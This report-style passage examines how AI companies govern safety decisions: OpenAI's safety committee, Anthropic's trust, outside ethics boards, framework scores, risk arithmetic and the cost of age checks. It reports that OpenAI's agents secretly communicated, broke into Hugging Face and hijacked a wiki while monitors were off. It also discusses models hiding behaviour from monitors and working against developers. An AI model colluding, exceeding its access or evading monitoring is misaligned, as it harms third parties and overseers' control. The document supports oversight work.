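In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 15% over the next three years. He was encouraged that the other SSC members took the problem seriously. He is probably not there to please management, since he criticised the company in public on his first day as a director. He asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but the SSC has so far given them little to verify.

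OpenAI's yearly report on progress toward its mission, which the agreements require it to publish, could fill some of that gap. The first was due around the end of October 2026. It had not appeared when Not For Private Gain published its review in September, and it does not seem to have come out by early December. The campaign wants the report to disclose when and how the SSC has required safeguards or delayed models.

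A court might force some disclosure first. California sued over the Hugging Face attack in November 2026, and the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the nonprofit and the company as defendants. But it refers to the two together as "OpenAI", so the court may never examine what the nonprofit's committee knew.

### Anthropic's trust

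Anthropic's independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, is one step further removed from product decisions. It chooses directors, who oversee management in the usual way.

The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. Under the original plan, described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust would elect one of five directors, then two, and eventually three. Anthropic says the trustees have backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They have no financial stake in the company, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

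Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees became a majority of its board when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined it. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong in October, examines the company's certificate of incorporation. The board has seven seats. Common shareholders elect two directors, currently the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei. Preferred shareholders elect one and the trust elects four, but one of the trust's seats was vacant. That left three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders, so the trust's appointees no longer had a majority, and the chief executive can break a tie.

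If the trust's three directors had wanted a stricter release check that month and the other three had opposed it, Dario Amodei would have decided. The trust could have prevented this by filling the seat. The trust's appointees also don't have to vote together, since they owe their duties to the company, as all directors do.

Even with a full board, the trust works slowly. If the trustees disliked a release decision, they could replace directors, who could then give management new orders, but by then the model might have been on sale for months. The trust can act faster by giving advice, which Anthropic describes as part of its role. Under the safety policy that applied in late 2025, the trust and the board both received reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards, and the board had to approve changes to the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive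 in charge of the policy, made the release decisions.

Under that division, an employee who wanted a new safeguard for a single release had to convince two executives. A permanent requirement in the policy had to go to the directors, which took longer, but management could not drop the resulting rule on its own.

Shareholders may also be able to override the trust. loops found no clause in the certificate that allows this, and assumes that any such clause is in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published. Anthropic's planned stock market listing, for which it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, adds another limit on the trust's power. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders will largely run the company through a special class of shares, that they and employees can together overrule the trust, and that the trust would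 take charge only after enough founders had left. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". If that reading is right, the trust will be a check on Anthropic's outside investors more than on its founders.

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) doubts that any of these structures makes much difference. The report compares OpenAI and Anthropic with Alphabet, the ordinary for-profit corporation that owns Google, and finds that all three put money ahead of mission when the two conflict, largely because AI costs so much to build. Anthropic, for example, had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The financial pressure is real, but the conclusion is too sweeping if Kolter's testimony is accurate, because delaying a model usually costs money. The structures may well be strong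 enough to win a few weeks for more testing but not to keep a very profitable model off the market. No public case has tested whether they could keep such a model off the market.

### Outside ethics boards

A company can also consult an outside ethics board, which usually consists of academics, lawyers and campaigners who advise directors or executives while keeping their own jobs. A chatbot company could recruit a child psychiatrist and a former school principal to advise on parental controls, and neither would depend on the company for a career. But most of these boards have no authority, and the company decides what to show them.

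Google announced an external AI council in 2019 and closed it about a week later, after employees petitioned against one of its members. The ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, lasted longer. Its members received a modest fee and met officially twice a year. In 2022 Axon announced plans for drones armed with Tasers to protect schools, without consulting the board on the announcement. The board had no power to stop the project, but nine of its 11 members resigned publicly, which led Axon to pause it. The resignations also ended the board, so its members could not use that pressure again.

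Meta's Oversight Board can order the company to restore or remove individual posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds the board through a separate trust, several years in advance, so that the company cannot easily punish an unwelcome ruling by cutting the budget. On wider policy, the board can only make recommendations, so it could not require Meta to build a feature that keeps posts encouraging self-harm away from teenagers.

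A company could give an ethics board a binding veto over a release by contract. But if the company broke the contract, a court would often award damages instead of blocking the release, and the board would have few financial losses to claim. Rights attached to shares, like those of Anthropic's trust, are generally easier to enforce. An outside board is therefore more useful for providing evidence and asking embarrassing questions about most safety features than for deciding on them.

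### What twelve companies have put in writing

OpenAI and Anthropic have published unusually detailed accounts of who decides on safety. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the two companies with the rest of the industry by scoring the safety frameworks of 12 companies. SB 53 now requires large developers to have this kind of document.

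The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, drew up 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on each criterion, from 0% if its framework did not mention the subject to 100% for an exemplary commitment. A firm promise earned more than a statement that the company "may consider" something. One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others then checked all the scores for consistency.

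OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver scored 90% on oversight by a board-level risk committee. Anthropic scored 25% because its board received reports and approved changes to the policy but had no designated risk committee. The other nine companies scored 10% or less: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and xAI.

Naver and OpenAI both score 90%, but their boards have different roles in stopping a launch. Under Naver's framework, the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision, so the matter should wait until the directors act. At OpenAI, management makes the decision, which stands unless the board intervenes. The board "may reverse" it or order a different course.

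Anthropic's 25% board score, taken alone, makes its risk governance look worse than the study found. On a separate criterion for oversight bodies outside the board, it scored 75% for its trust, while ten of the 12 companies scored zero. Its overall risk governance score was the highest, at 49%, compared with 35% for OpenAI and a median of 20%.

The frameworks of the three large technology companies contain little about their boards and don't specify which directors, if any, would see a proposal for a new safeguard. Google DeepMind's framework mentions "appropriate corporate governance bodies" that review updates but doesn't name them. The company has elsewhere described an internal Responsibility and Safety Council that recommends whether projects should go ahead. Microsoft's framework leaves decisions to designated senior executives and makes the policy subject to independent internal audit,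 which earned it the top score on that criterion, 50%. Meta's framework refers to a leadership team.

Their boards may do more than this suggests, because the researchers scored written commitments, not conduct. Meta's board has assigned AI to one of its committees, but the researchers counted only what was in the company's framework. Companies can also do less than they promise. xAI committed to sharing test results, then released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them. The researchers also didn't judge whether a process was any good, so a committee that meets once a year and approves everything could score well. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge these limits and disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall.

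Some of the scores are now out of date. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, too late for the study. In May, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* made the board of its Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing severe risks under EU rules. Under the same framework, OpenAI's legal department manages the drafting of important changes, which the company then presents to the SSC "for oversight". In 2024 the company had said the SSC would approve its framework for model launches, though that promise may apply only to the older Preparedness Framework. Without the power of approval, the SSC might not be able to reject a change.

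The White House accord of September 2026 could make a bigger difference to the lowest-scoring companies. Four of its six signatories (Google, Meta, NVIDIA and xAI) were among the nine companies that scored 10% or less for the kind of board committee they have now promised.

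## Assessing the risk and checking what directors are told

A committee that can stop a launch needs to know when to do so. Its members rarely test a product themselves, so they depend on a risk assessment that staff write and executives usually edit. Directors need to judge whether the assessment is sound and whether it leaves out something staff know.

### Estimating the harm

In this example, a chatbot has two million users aged 13 to 17, and its safety team proposes parental controls that alert a parent when a teenager's messages suggest a risk of self-harm. The figures below are hypothetical, but a real assessment would go through the same steps.

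The team first describes the harm precisely enough to count it. For example, it might count conversations in which a teenager mentions hurting themselves and the chatbot carries on without pointing them to help. Reviewers can look for these in a sample of conversations, whereas "teenagers may come to harm" is too vague to count. Other harms, such as lost sleep, need their own descriptions.

The team then estimates how often the harm happens without the feature, and how bad it is. Suppose the sample suggests that one teenager in 1,000 has a conversation about self-harm each year, or 2,000 conversations in total. If the chatbot responds badly in a tenth of them, there are 200 bad conversations a year. Most would not lead to an injury, but a few could end in a death, so the team should report the range of outcomes as well as the average.

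The next step is to estimate how much the feature would reduce the risk. In tests, the alerts reach a parent 60% of the time, but they work only if a parent has linked an account. If one family in five does so, the alerts reach a parent in 12% of the bad conversations, or 24 of the 200. A hastily written paper might leave this out and present the feature as a 60% reduction in risk. Even 12% may be too optimistic, because the teenagers at greatest risk may be the least likely to have a parent who sets up the controls, and a parent who gets an alert may not know what to do.

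Directors can use the same arithmetic to decide which improvement to ask for. Raising the success rate of the alerts from 60% to 80% would cover eight more conversations a year, while doubling the share of families who link accounts would cover 24 more.

If every alert that reached a parent prevented the harm, the residual risk would be 176 bad conversations a year. That figure looks more exact than it is. If the true starting number could be between 100 and 400, and the feature could prevent between 5% and 20% of them, the residual risk is between 80 and 380. Directors should see that range and the reason for it. If most of the uncertainty comes from a small sample, the team could read more conversations before the vote.

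Finally, the board compares the result with its risk appetite. Without a stated limit, management can describe any remaining risk as acceptable. If the board had earlier decided to accept no more than 50 such conversations a year, parental controls would help but not be enough. The directors could ask for a stronger feature, restrict what the chatbot discusses with teenagers, or raise the limit. There may be good reasons to raise it, but the directors would have to do so openly and record why.

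### Why an accuracy threshold is a board's choice

In *The Case for AI Risk Appetite Reviews*, an article for the National Association of Corporate Directors, Petro argues that boards should define their AI risk appetite explicitly. Petro uses health care to show that decisions about AI accuracy can be governance choices even when they look technical, because they affect stakeholders, running costs and the organisation's reputation.

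For example, a hypothetical hospital uses AI to check 10,000 scans a year, of which 100 show cancer. At a sensitive setting, the software catches 95 of the cancers but also flags 1,500 healthy patients. At a stricter setting, it flags only 300 healthy patients but catches 85 cancers. The sensitive setting therefore finds ten more cancers, but 1,200 more people go through a frightening wait and a test they didn't need.

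Engineers can measure both kinds of error, and a better model might reduce both. But for any given model, somebody has to decide how many false alarms to accept in exchange for an early diagnosis, and more testing will not settle that. If the board doesn't decide, an engineer will, probably by keeping the default setting.

Age estimation involves the same choice. A company could treat users as teenagers unless the software is at least 95% sure that they are adults. Few teenagers would then get the adult version, but many adults would get the restricted one, and some would leave. If the company required only 80%, more adults would stay, but more teenagers would get the adult version. Directors can set the largest share of teenagers that the company may mistake for adults, and let the engineers work out how to stay within it, including what percentage to require.

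### Risks that nobody can count

For dangers such as a chatbot helping someone build a biological weapon, developers test what a model can do and infer the risk from the results. Reviewers cannot learn how often such help occurs by sampling past conversations.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation such as election interference. It sets three tiers of capability for each of the first three risks, though the tiers for loss of control are still mostly exploratory. OpenAI has not yet set tiers for manipulation, which it thinks it can handle better by monitoring a model after release.

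| Tier | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers help that is publicly available, or technical help with known methods | Has little advantage over a search engine, or gives experts minor help | Completes multi-step tasks below expert level, and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests |
| 2 | Lets small organisations attack on a larger scale, for example by automating whole operations | Gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat | Roughly matches an expert on long tasks and can reliably evade detection in many tests |
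| 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without a person | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and can hide its behaviour from monitors |

Before releasing a model, OpenAI compares its test results with preset scores that suggest the model may have reached a new tier. Staff then consider other evidence, including attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model, and make an overall judgment. OpenAI treats the capability it finds in a single round of testing as a minimum, because users may later find ways to get more out of the model. It has also treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out.

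A tier describes what a model can do, not how much risk remains once safeguards are in place. A capable model with good filters may be safer to release than a weaker one with none. OpenAI therefore also judges whether the safeguards reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. It does not release the model unless they do, in which case it records why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make that reasoning invalid.

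Those conditions are probably the most useful part of the procedure for a director. Suppose management justifies a release by saying that a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests in tests, and agrees to reopen the decision if the rate falls below 95%. A director can ask for the latest rate at every meeting without knowing how the filter works.

A weakness of OpenAI's approach is that it does not say in numbers how much risk is acceptable. It also leaves the first decision to executives. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject them. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees those decisions and can halt a release. Unless the committee states how much risk it will accept, it can only check leadership's decisions against management's own idea of acceptable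 risk.

A threshold also helps less if the company hasn't decided what to do when a model crosses it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra was the first model the company had rated Critical for cybersecurity, a level that requires safeguards even during development. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI had not updated its Preparedness Framework since April 2025 and had never specified the safeguards for that level, so it was improvising them. OpenAI had promised in August to adopt new safeguards and update the framework, and had slowed its training in the meantime. Directors can settle such questions more calmly if they do so long before a launch.

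### What a safety case adds

A safety case explains why a company believes a product is safe, which test scores and tiers alone do not. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases.

An assessment that began at OpenAI in late 2026 shows what such an argument could look like. The evaluator Apollo Research is examining whether models could secretly work against their developers. It is checking four claims: that training did not reward this behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, that it has not happened during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. If all four held, OpenAI would have a good argument that its models are not secretly working against it.

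Listing the claims separately helps directors find the weakest one. A model that detects a test may behave well only during that test, so the second claim needs support from the others. A director with no technical training can still ask whether the monitors were switched on.

The same method works for parental controls. The main claim might be that the controls reduce serious harm to teenagers. That depends on parents linking their accounts, the software recognising distress, and parents responding well to alerts. A team may have excellent evidence that the software recognises distress but almost none about whether parents will link their accounts or respond well.

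Safety cases for AI are still at an early stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls them an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. A long document called a safety case may therefore contain much less evidence than the name implies. A well-written case can also persuade directors by leaving out whatever doesn't fit, so they should ask someone outside the team to argue against it.

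### What the board's papers should contain

Directors need enough in writing to follow the reasoning and notice what is missing. For a proposed safety feature, the papers should contain:

- the decision that management is asking for, and whether the directors are approving, overseeing or advising
- a description of the harm, the number of people exposed to it and the source of that number
- the risk with and without the feature, as ranges, with the assumption that matters most
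- the residual risk, next to the limit the board has set
- the options that management rejected, including at least one stronger than the proposal
- the safety team's recommendation in its own words, with any disagreement
- related incidents and near misses, with the date when staff first noticed each one
- any test or review that the company skipped, who allowed it and the written advice they relied on
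- the conditions under which the board should reconsider its decision

The summary should fit on two or three pages, with the evidence attached, because directors can miss a problem in a 300-page bundle.

### Two accounts from OpenAI

Even well-prepared board papers mislead directors if the people who supply the facts get them wrong. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that Sam Altman had once wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no".

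Harrison Dupré's article does not include a response from Altman. Murati now runs a rival AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, and Elon Musk, who brought the lawsuit, owns another. Her account is still better evidence than an anonymous leak, because she was under oath and describing a conversation she had taken part in. But it is only one side of that conversation, and it does not prove that Altman meant to mislead her.

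Murati was an executive, so the testimony does not show what the directors heard. But if a chief technology officer can get wrong information about a safety review, so can a board that relies on her. A simple precaution is to require the lawyers to confirm any exemption from a safety review in writing, directly to the committee.

Helen Toner, an OpenAI director until November 2023, said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter. She also said that Altman had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

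Altman said he disagreed with Toner's recollection of events. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, replied that an outside law firm had reviewed Altman's dismissal and concluded that concerns about product safety were not the reason for it. Taylor's reply addresses why the directors dismissed Altman, but not whether they knew about the launch. Toner had voted to dismiss him, so she has an interest in how people judge that decision.

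Management could have had an innocent reason for not telling the board. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview, and few people expected it to become one of the most popular products in the world. A rule that executives must report "major" launches would not have helped if they thought this one was minor. A better rule would require a report on every product that is open to the public, even if most reports are only a paragraph long.

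### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Not For Private Gain reports that the agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had been communicating with one another since 12 May. An OpenAI team noticed this that month but did not understand its significance.

In late June, staff decided not to stop the evaluation behind the suspicious activity. The agents crashed a server on 4 July, and staff restarted the evaluation within days. After the break-in, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI disclosed its role publicly on 21 July. One employee later admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

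OpenAI also acknowledged that the software it uses to monitor models' reasoning had not been running on these evaluations. A report to directors that described the monitoring system without mentioning this gap would have been accurate but badly misleading.

The public still does not know when the SSC first heard about this. If nobody told the committee until after the attack, the company lacked a working way to warn it. If the members heard in June and did nothing, they were at fault. OpenAI has said that the SSC will oversee its investigation of the incident, which makes it more important to know whether the committee had any part in what happened.

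The signs are easier to read in hindsight. The people who noticed the messages in May were presumably watching many agents do odd things, and a committee of part-time directors could not have reviewed every incident. There was a much stronger reason to tell directors after the server crash, before staff restarted the evaluation. A board could require a report whenever an AI system gains access it should not have, and require someone outside the testing team to approve any restart.

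OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published two months before the attack, describes how staff should investigate incidents, notify "appropriate internal teams" and report to the authorities where the law requires it. Its section on incidents does not mention telling the SSC. The company may have an internal rule requiring this, but outsiders cannot tell from the framework.

Delays in public disclosure continued into the autumn. Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, but disclosed it only after independent researchers had. The company has conceded that it needs clearer disclosure standards. Directors may have known about the wiki long before the public did, but a company without clear rules on when to tell outsiders may also lack them for its board.

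### A letter to the committee

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. On 8 October the three published a letter to the SSC and two other advisory groups. They wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

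They denied leaking to the press and said they had worked within the company's norms. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator, during the Hugging Face investigation, when, they wrote, "internal policies were being developed in real time". Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring, and had been discussing this work with board members and senior executives. Wang had asked the IT department to remove her access to an executive's inbox. She accidentally opened a sensitive email through that access and reported it within minutes.

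The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, to avoid changes that make its models harder to monitor, and to set out clearly how employees may work with safety organisations.

OpenAI responded the next day, saying a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

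The two sides disagree most directly about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI has not published what the researchers shared or which policies they broke, so outsiders cannot settle the question. A company is entitled to protect its secrets, and some of the information reportedly concerned the architecture of OpenAI's systems. But the SSC could ask for the investigation file and the policies in force at the time, and compare them with the letter.

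The committee has a practical reason to do this whoever is right. Safety staff who think they could be fired over a normal conversation will be less likely to raise a half-formed worry. The team that noticed the agents' messages in May had that kind of worry.

### Getting past management

Direct access to directors is the easiest remedy. Audit committees commonly meet a company's outside auditors without executives in the room, and a safety committee can do the same with the head of safety. The committee could also require management to forward the Safety Advisory Group's original advice whenever leadership rejects it. Directors would then hear about disagreements without an employee having to go over the chief executive's head.

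Access works less well when directors don't know what to ask, or when the head of safety depends on the chief executive for promotion. The committee could reduce the second problem by requiring its own consent before the company dismisses or demotes the head of safety.

Protected reporting helps employees further down the company raise concerns. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) protects staff who raise concerns in good faith from retaliation and requires managers to pass those concerns on promptly. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the policy the most comprehensive of its kind among frontier AI companies. AIWI campaigns for such policies and had given OpenAI detailed feedback on the previous version.

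Employees can also use an anonymous phone line, but their reports go to the company's own legal, compliance, employee relations and security teams. When it published the policy, OpenAI (2026) said that certain issues "may also be shared" with the board's Audit Committee, but did not mention the SSC. A warning about a dangerous model could therefore reach directors who specialise in accounts, or no directors. California's SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring quarterly reports to directors on concerns about catastrophic risk, but a concern about teenagers' safety would rarely qualify.

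Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI whom Nolan quotes, says California protects whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or people inside their company. He knows of no law that protects someone who gives information to a private safety group, and he thinks there probably shouldn't be one. An employee who wants legal protection is therefore better off writing to the SSC than to METR, so it is important that the committee has an address and someone who reads the mail.

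### Assessors inside the company

Both remedies depend on employees noticing a problem and being willing to report it. Anthropic and OpenAI have recently let outside evaluators work inside their companies and look for problems themselves. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this practice. Evaluators used to test mainly the finished model, shortly before release, so they could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research is paid to do this kind of work, but the timing of the incident supports its argument.

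Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had given a team from METR "employee-like access". The six evaluators have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to a Ukrainian news report by Syzov (2026). Anthropic encourages staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require redactions in a few categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

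Altman had promised similar access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Their access is narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its six-week pilot is "not comparable" to employee-like access. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

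The limits on conversations with employees may be the most damaging. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo Research's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. An employee who thinks management is hiding something is unlikely to approach an assessor on those terms. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal chat.

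OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can request an official statement about anything they learn informally. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that its team, which will spend four months at OpenAI, may publicly explain the limits of its work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise.

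Evaluators also differ in how independent they are. Under Anthropic's standard, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs and equipment. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work. He also cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, an idea Goodfire reportedly turned down.

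A board should care more about what its own members learn than about what the public learns, which is the focus of most of the criticism. Transluce's terms are better on this point than they first appear, because Transluce will give the SSC its complete, unredacted findings and can take concerns straight to the committee if OpenAI's executives don't resolve them. If the findings are bad, the directors will not be able to say that management kept them from the board.

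OpenAI's first assessments cover how models behave during training and internal use, so they will not help a board decide on parental controls. Directors could commission a smaller study of those controls on similar terms. Outside testers could set up family accounts, send the messages a distressed teenager might write, and count how many alerts reach a parent. The testers would send their full report to the committee and to management on the same day.

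## Working out the commercial case and the ethical case

Once directors trust the estimate of how much harm a feature would prevent, they have to decide whether preventing it is worth the money. The commercial case is the argument that the feature would benefit the company financially. The ethical case is the argument for building it because of the harm it would prevent, whether or not the company benefits financially. Management should work out the two cases separately, because otherwise directors cannot tell how much money they would be giving up to prevent the harm.

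### Costs and benefits to the company

The cost of building a feature is usually the easiest to estimate, since it is mostly engineers' time. For as long as the feature runs, the company also pays for computing on every message it checks, for staff who handle appeals, and perhaps for an outside firm that verifies identity documents.

Lost use is harder to predict. Some users leave, and others stay but use the product less. Part of the loss comes from people the feature wasn't meant to restrict, such as an adult whom age-estimation software mistakes for a teenager. These users should be listed separately in the board's papers, because better software or a quick appeal can win them back.

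Delay matters most for release checks. If a company expects a new model to earn $20 million a month, a six-week check postpones $30 million of revenue. The company may still earn most of that money later, unless customers sign with a rival in the meantime, so the delay costs between nothing and $30 million. An executive who wants to launch will probably quote $30 million.

The largest benefit is usually avoiding the cost of lawsuits, fines and settlements. A feature can also win or keep customers, such as schools that refuse to buy a chatbot without age controls.

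A safety feature can also make compliance easier. If a law is likely to require age checks in two years, the company will probably have to build them anyway, and building them now adds only two years of running costs and some lost use. A board paper that compares building the checks now with never building them would overstate their cost.

### An invented example

Suppose a chatbot earns $900 million a year, and its maker is considering age estimation combined with parental controls. All the figures here are invented. The feature would cost $12 million to build, which the finance staff spread over three years, and $8 million a year to run. They expect it to reduce revenue by 2%.

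The lawyers think the company has a 4% chance each year of a liability costing $1.2 billion, and that the feature would cut that chance to 2.5%. This reduction of 1.5 percentage points is worth $18 million a year on average. The sales staff expect the feature to keep contracts worth $5 million that would otherwise go to rivals.

| Item | Effect per year |
|---|---|
| Building cost, spread over three years | −$4 million |
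| Running cost | −$8 million |
| Lost revenue | −$18 million |
| Avoided liability | +$18 million |
| Kept contracts | +$5 million |
| **Total** | **−$7 million** |

On these figures, the feature loses $7 million a year. It would break even if the liability were about $1.67 billion instead of $1.2 billion, and would make the company $20 million a year if the liability were $3 billion. Directors may find the break-even figure more useful than the total, because they are unlikely to agree on exactly what a lawsuit would cost but can discuss whether the cost could plausibly reach $1.67 billion.

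The board should test the other estimates in the same way. The feature would also break even if it lost about 1.2% of revenue instead of 2%. The lost profit is smaller than the lost revenue because the company no longer pays for the computing those users consumed. If it spends 40 cents to earn each dollar, the lost users cost it $10.8 million in profit, and the kept contracts bring in $3 million. The yearly loss then shrinks from $7 million to $1.8 million.

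The lawyers' estimate is the figure in the table most favorable to the feature. It assumes that the feature cuts the risk from 4% to 2.5%, a drop of more than a third, although parental controls that few families switch on might prevent far less of the harm. The lawyers may have a good reason, such as that a court would be more lenient because the company had taken precautions. If they don't, and the risk falls only to 3.5%, the feature loses $19 million a year.

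### What age checks cost Roblox

The 2% figure for lost revenue would be the hardest for the finance staff to defend, because few companies publish how a safety feature affected their sales. Roblox, a platform for games made by its users, is an exception. It began requiring an age check for text and voice chat in three countries in late 2025 and extended the rule worldwide in early January 2026. As a listed company, it has had to report its results every quarter since.

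Roblox measures its sales in bookings, which are roughly what users spend in a period, mostly on virtual currency. In Roblox's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*, published in February 2026, management said the checks were reducing bookings growth by a low single-digit percentage. It forecast growth of 22% to 26% for the year and said the forecast included the expected effect of the checks.

Twelve weeks later, management cut the forecast to between 8% and 12%, blaming "safety headwinds" in Roblox's *Q1 2026 Earnings Shareholder Letter* (2026). Users who had not completed a check could no longer chat, those who had completed one found fewer people to chat with, and fewer new users joined. The cut lowered the midpoint of the forecast by about $950 million, or 11%. An 11% loss would cost the invented chatbot company about $100 million a year instead of $18 million.

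The age checks may not account for the whole cut. Roblox was also testing changes to its recommendation system that it expected to reduce bookings for a while. A company might also prefer to blame a slowdown on child safety rather than a shortage of popular new games. Still, Roblox had strong reasons to get the February forecast right, and it badly underestimated the cost of the age checks even though it was already measuring that cost.

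The later results are even harder to interpret. Bookings in the third quarter of 2026 were 12% lower than a year earlier, and Roblox expected a fall of 10% to 15% in the fourth. According to Mobilegamer.biz's *Roblox shares fall as it beats billings guidance but growth stalls* (2026), the safety tools had damaged engagement. But the 2025 comparison period also included two enormously popular games, *Steal a Brainrot* and *Grow a Garden*.

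Some of the drop in use seems to have been temporary. Roblox had 144 million daily users in the last quarter of 2025. Takahashi (2026) reports in *Roblox grows revenues in Q3 by 16%, but stock falls* that this number fell to 123 million in the second quarter of 2026 and recovered to 138 million in the third. Over the six months to September, the share of daily users who had completed an age check rose from 51% to 64%.

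Roblox's revenue rose 16% in the same quarter that its bookings fell 12%. The company records most of each sale as revenue over about 27 months, the average time a paying user stays, so that quarter's revenue still included money users had spent before the checks began. Directors who want to know how a safety feature affects sales should therefore ask for a measure that responds quickly, such as bookings.

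A chatbot company would probably lose less than Roblox did. Roblox users chat with one another, so each person who skips the age check makes the service a little worse for everyone else, while a conversation with a chatbot doesn't depend on other users. Most users also don't have to do anything when software estimates their age from behaviour, whereas Roblox asked everyone who wanted to chat to complete a check.

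Roblox also benefited from the checks, learning that its users were younger than they had claimed and that US adults on the platform spent over 50% more than under-18s. It now pays game makers a higher rate for what those adults spend in certain games. Management expects safety to help the company grow in the long run, though the results so far cannot confirm that.

In the first quarter of 2026, Roblox set aside $57 million for settlements with US states over the protection of young users, much less than the $950 million cut in its forecast. A director who had looked only at these two figures would have struggled to make a commercial case for the checks. But the $57 million does not include the cost of the platform changes that the settlements require, and more claims could follow.

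Underestimating the cost of the checks also led to a lawsuit. According to BFA Law's *Roblox Corporation Class Action Lawsuit* (2026), Roblox's shares fell 18% the day after it cut the forecast, and investors sued, alleging that the company had misled them about the effect of the checks. BFA Law represents investors and was looking for clients when it published that account, and no court has decided whether the allegations are true. Quartz (2026) reported that the shares fell another 29% in one day at the end of July, after a weak third-quarter forecast. A board that approves a costly feature should make sure the company gives investors the same range of estimates that the directors saw.

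### Character.AI gives up its youngest users

Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, went further than an age check. Families have sued its owner, Character Technologies, over teenagers' suicides. On 29 October 2025, the company announced that under-18s would lose open-ended chat, according to *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025). It first limited them to two hours of chat a day, and eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, confirms that the chats ended on 25 November.

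SiliconANGLE (2025) put the number of affected users at about 10% of 20 million. Some may have stayed, since teenagers kept access to other features, such as a feed of AI-generated videos. The company's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told TIME that "if it means some users churn, then some users churn".

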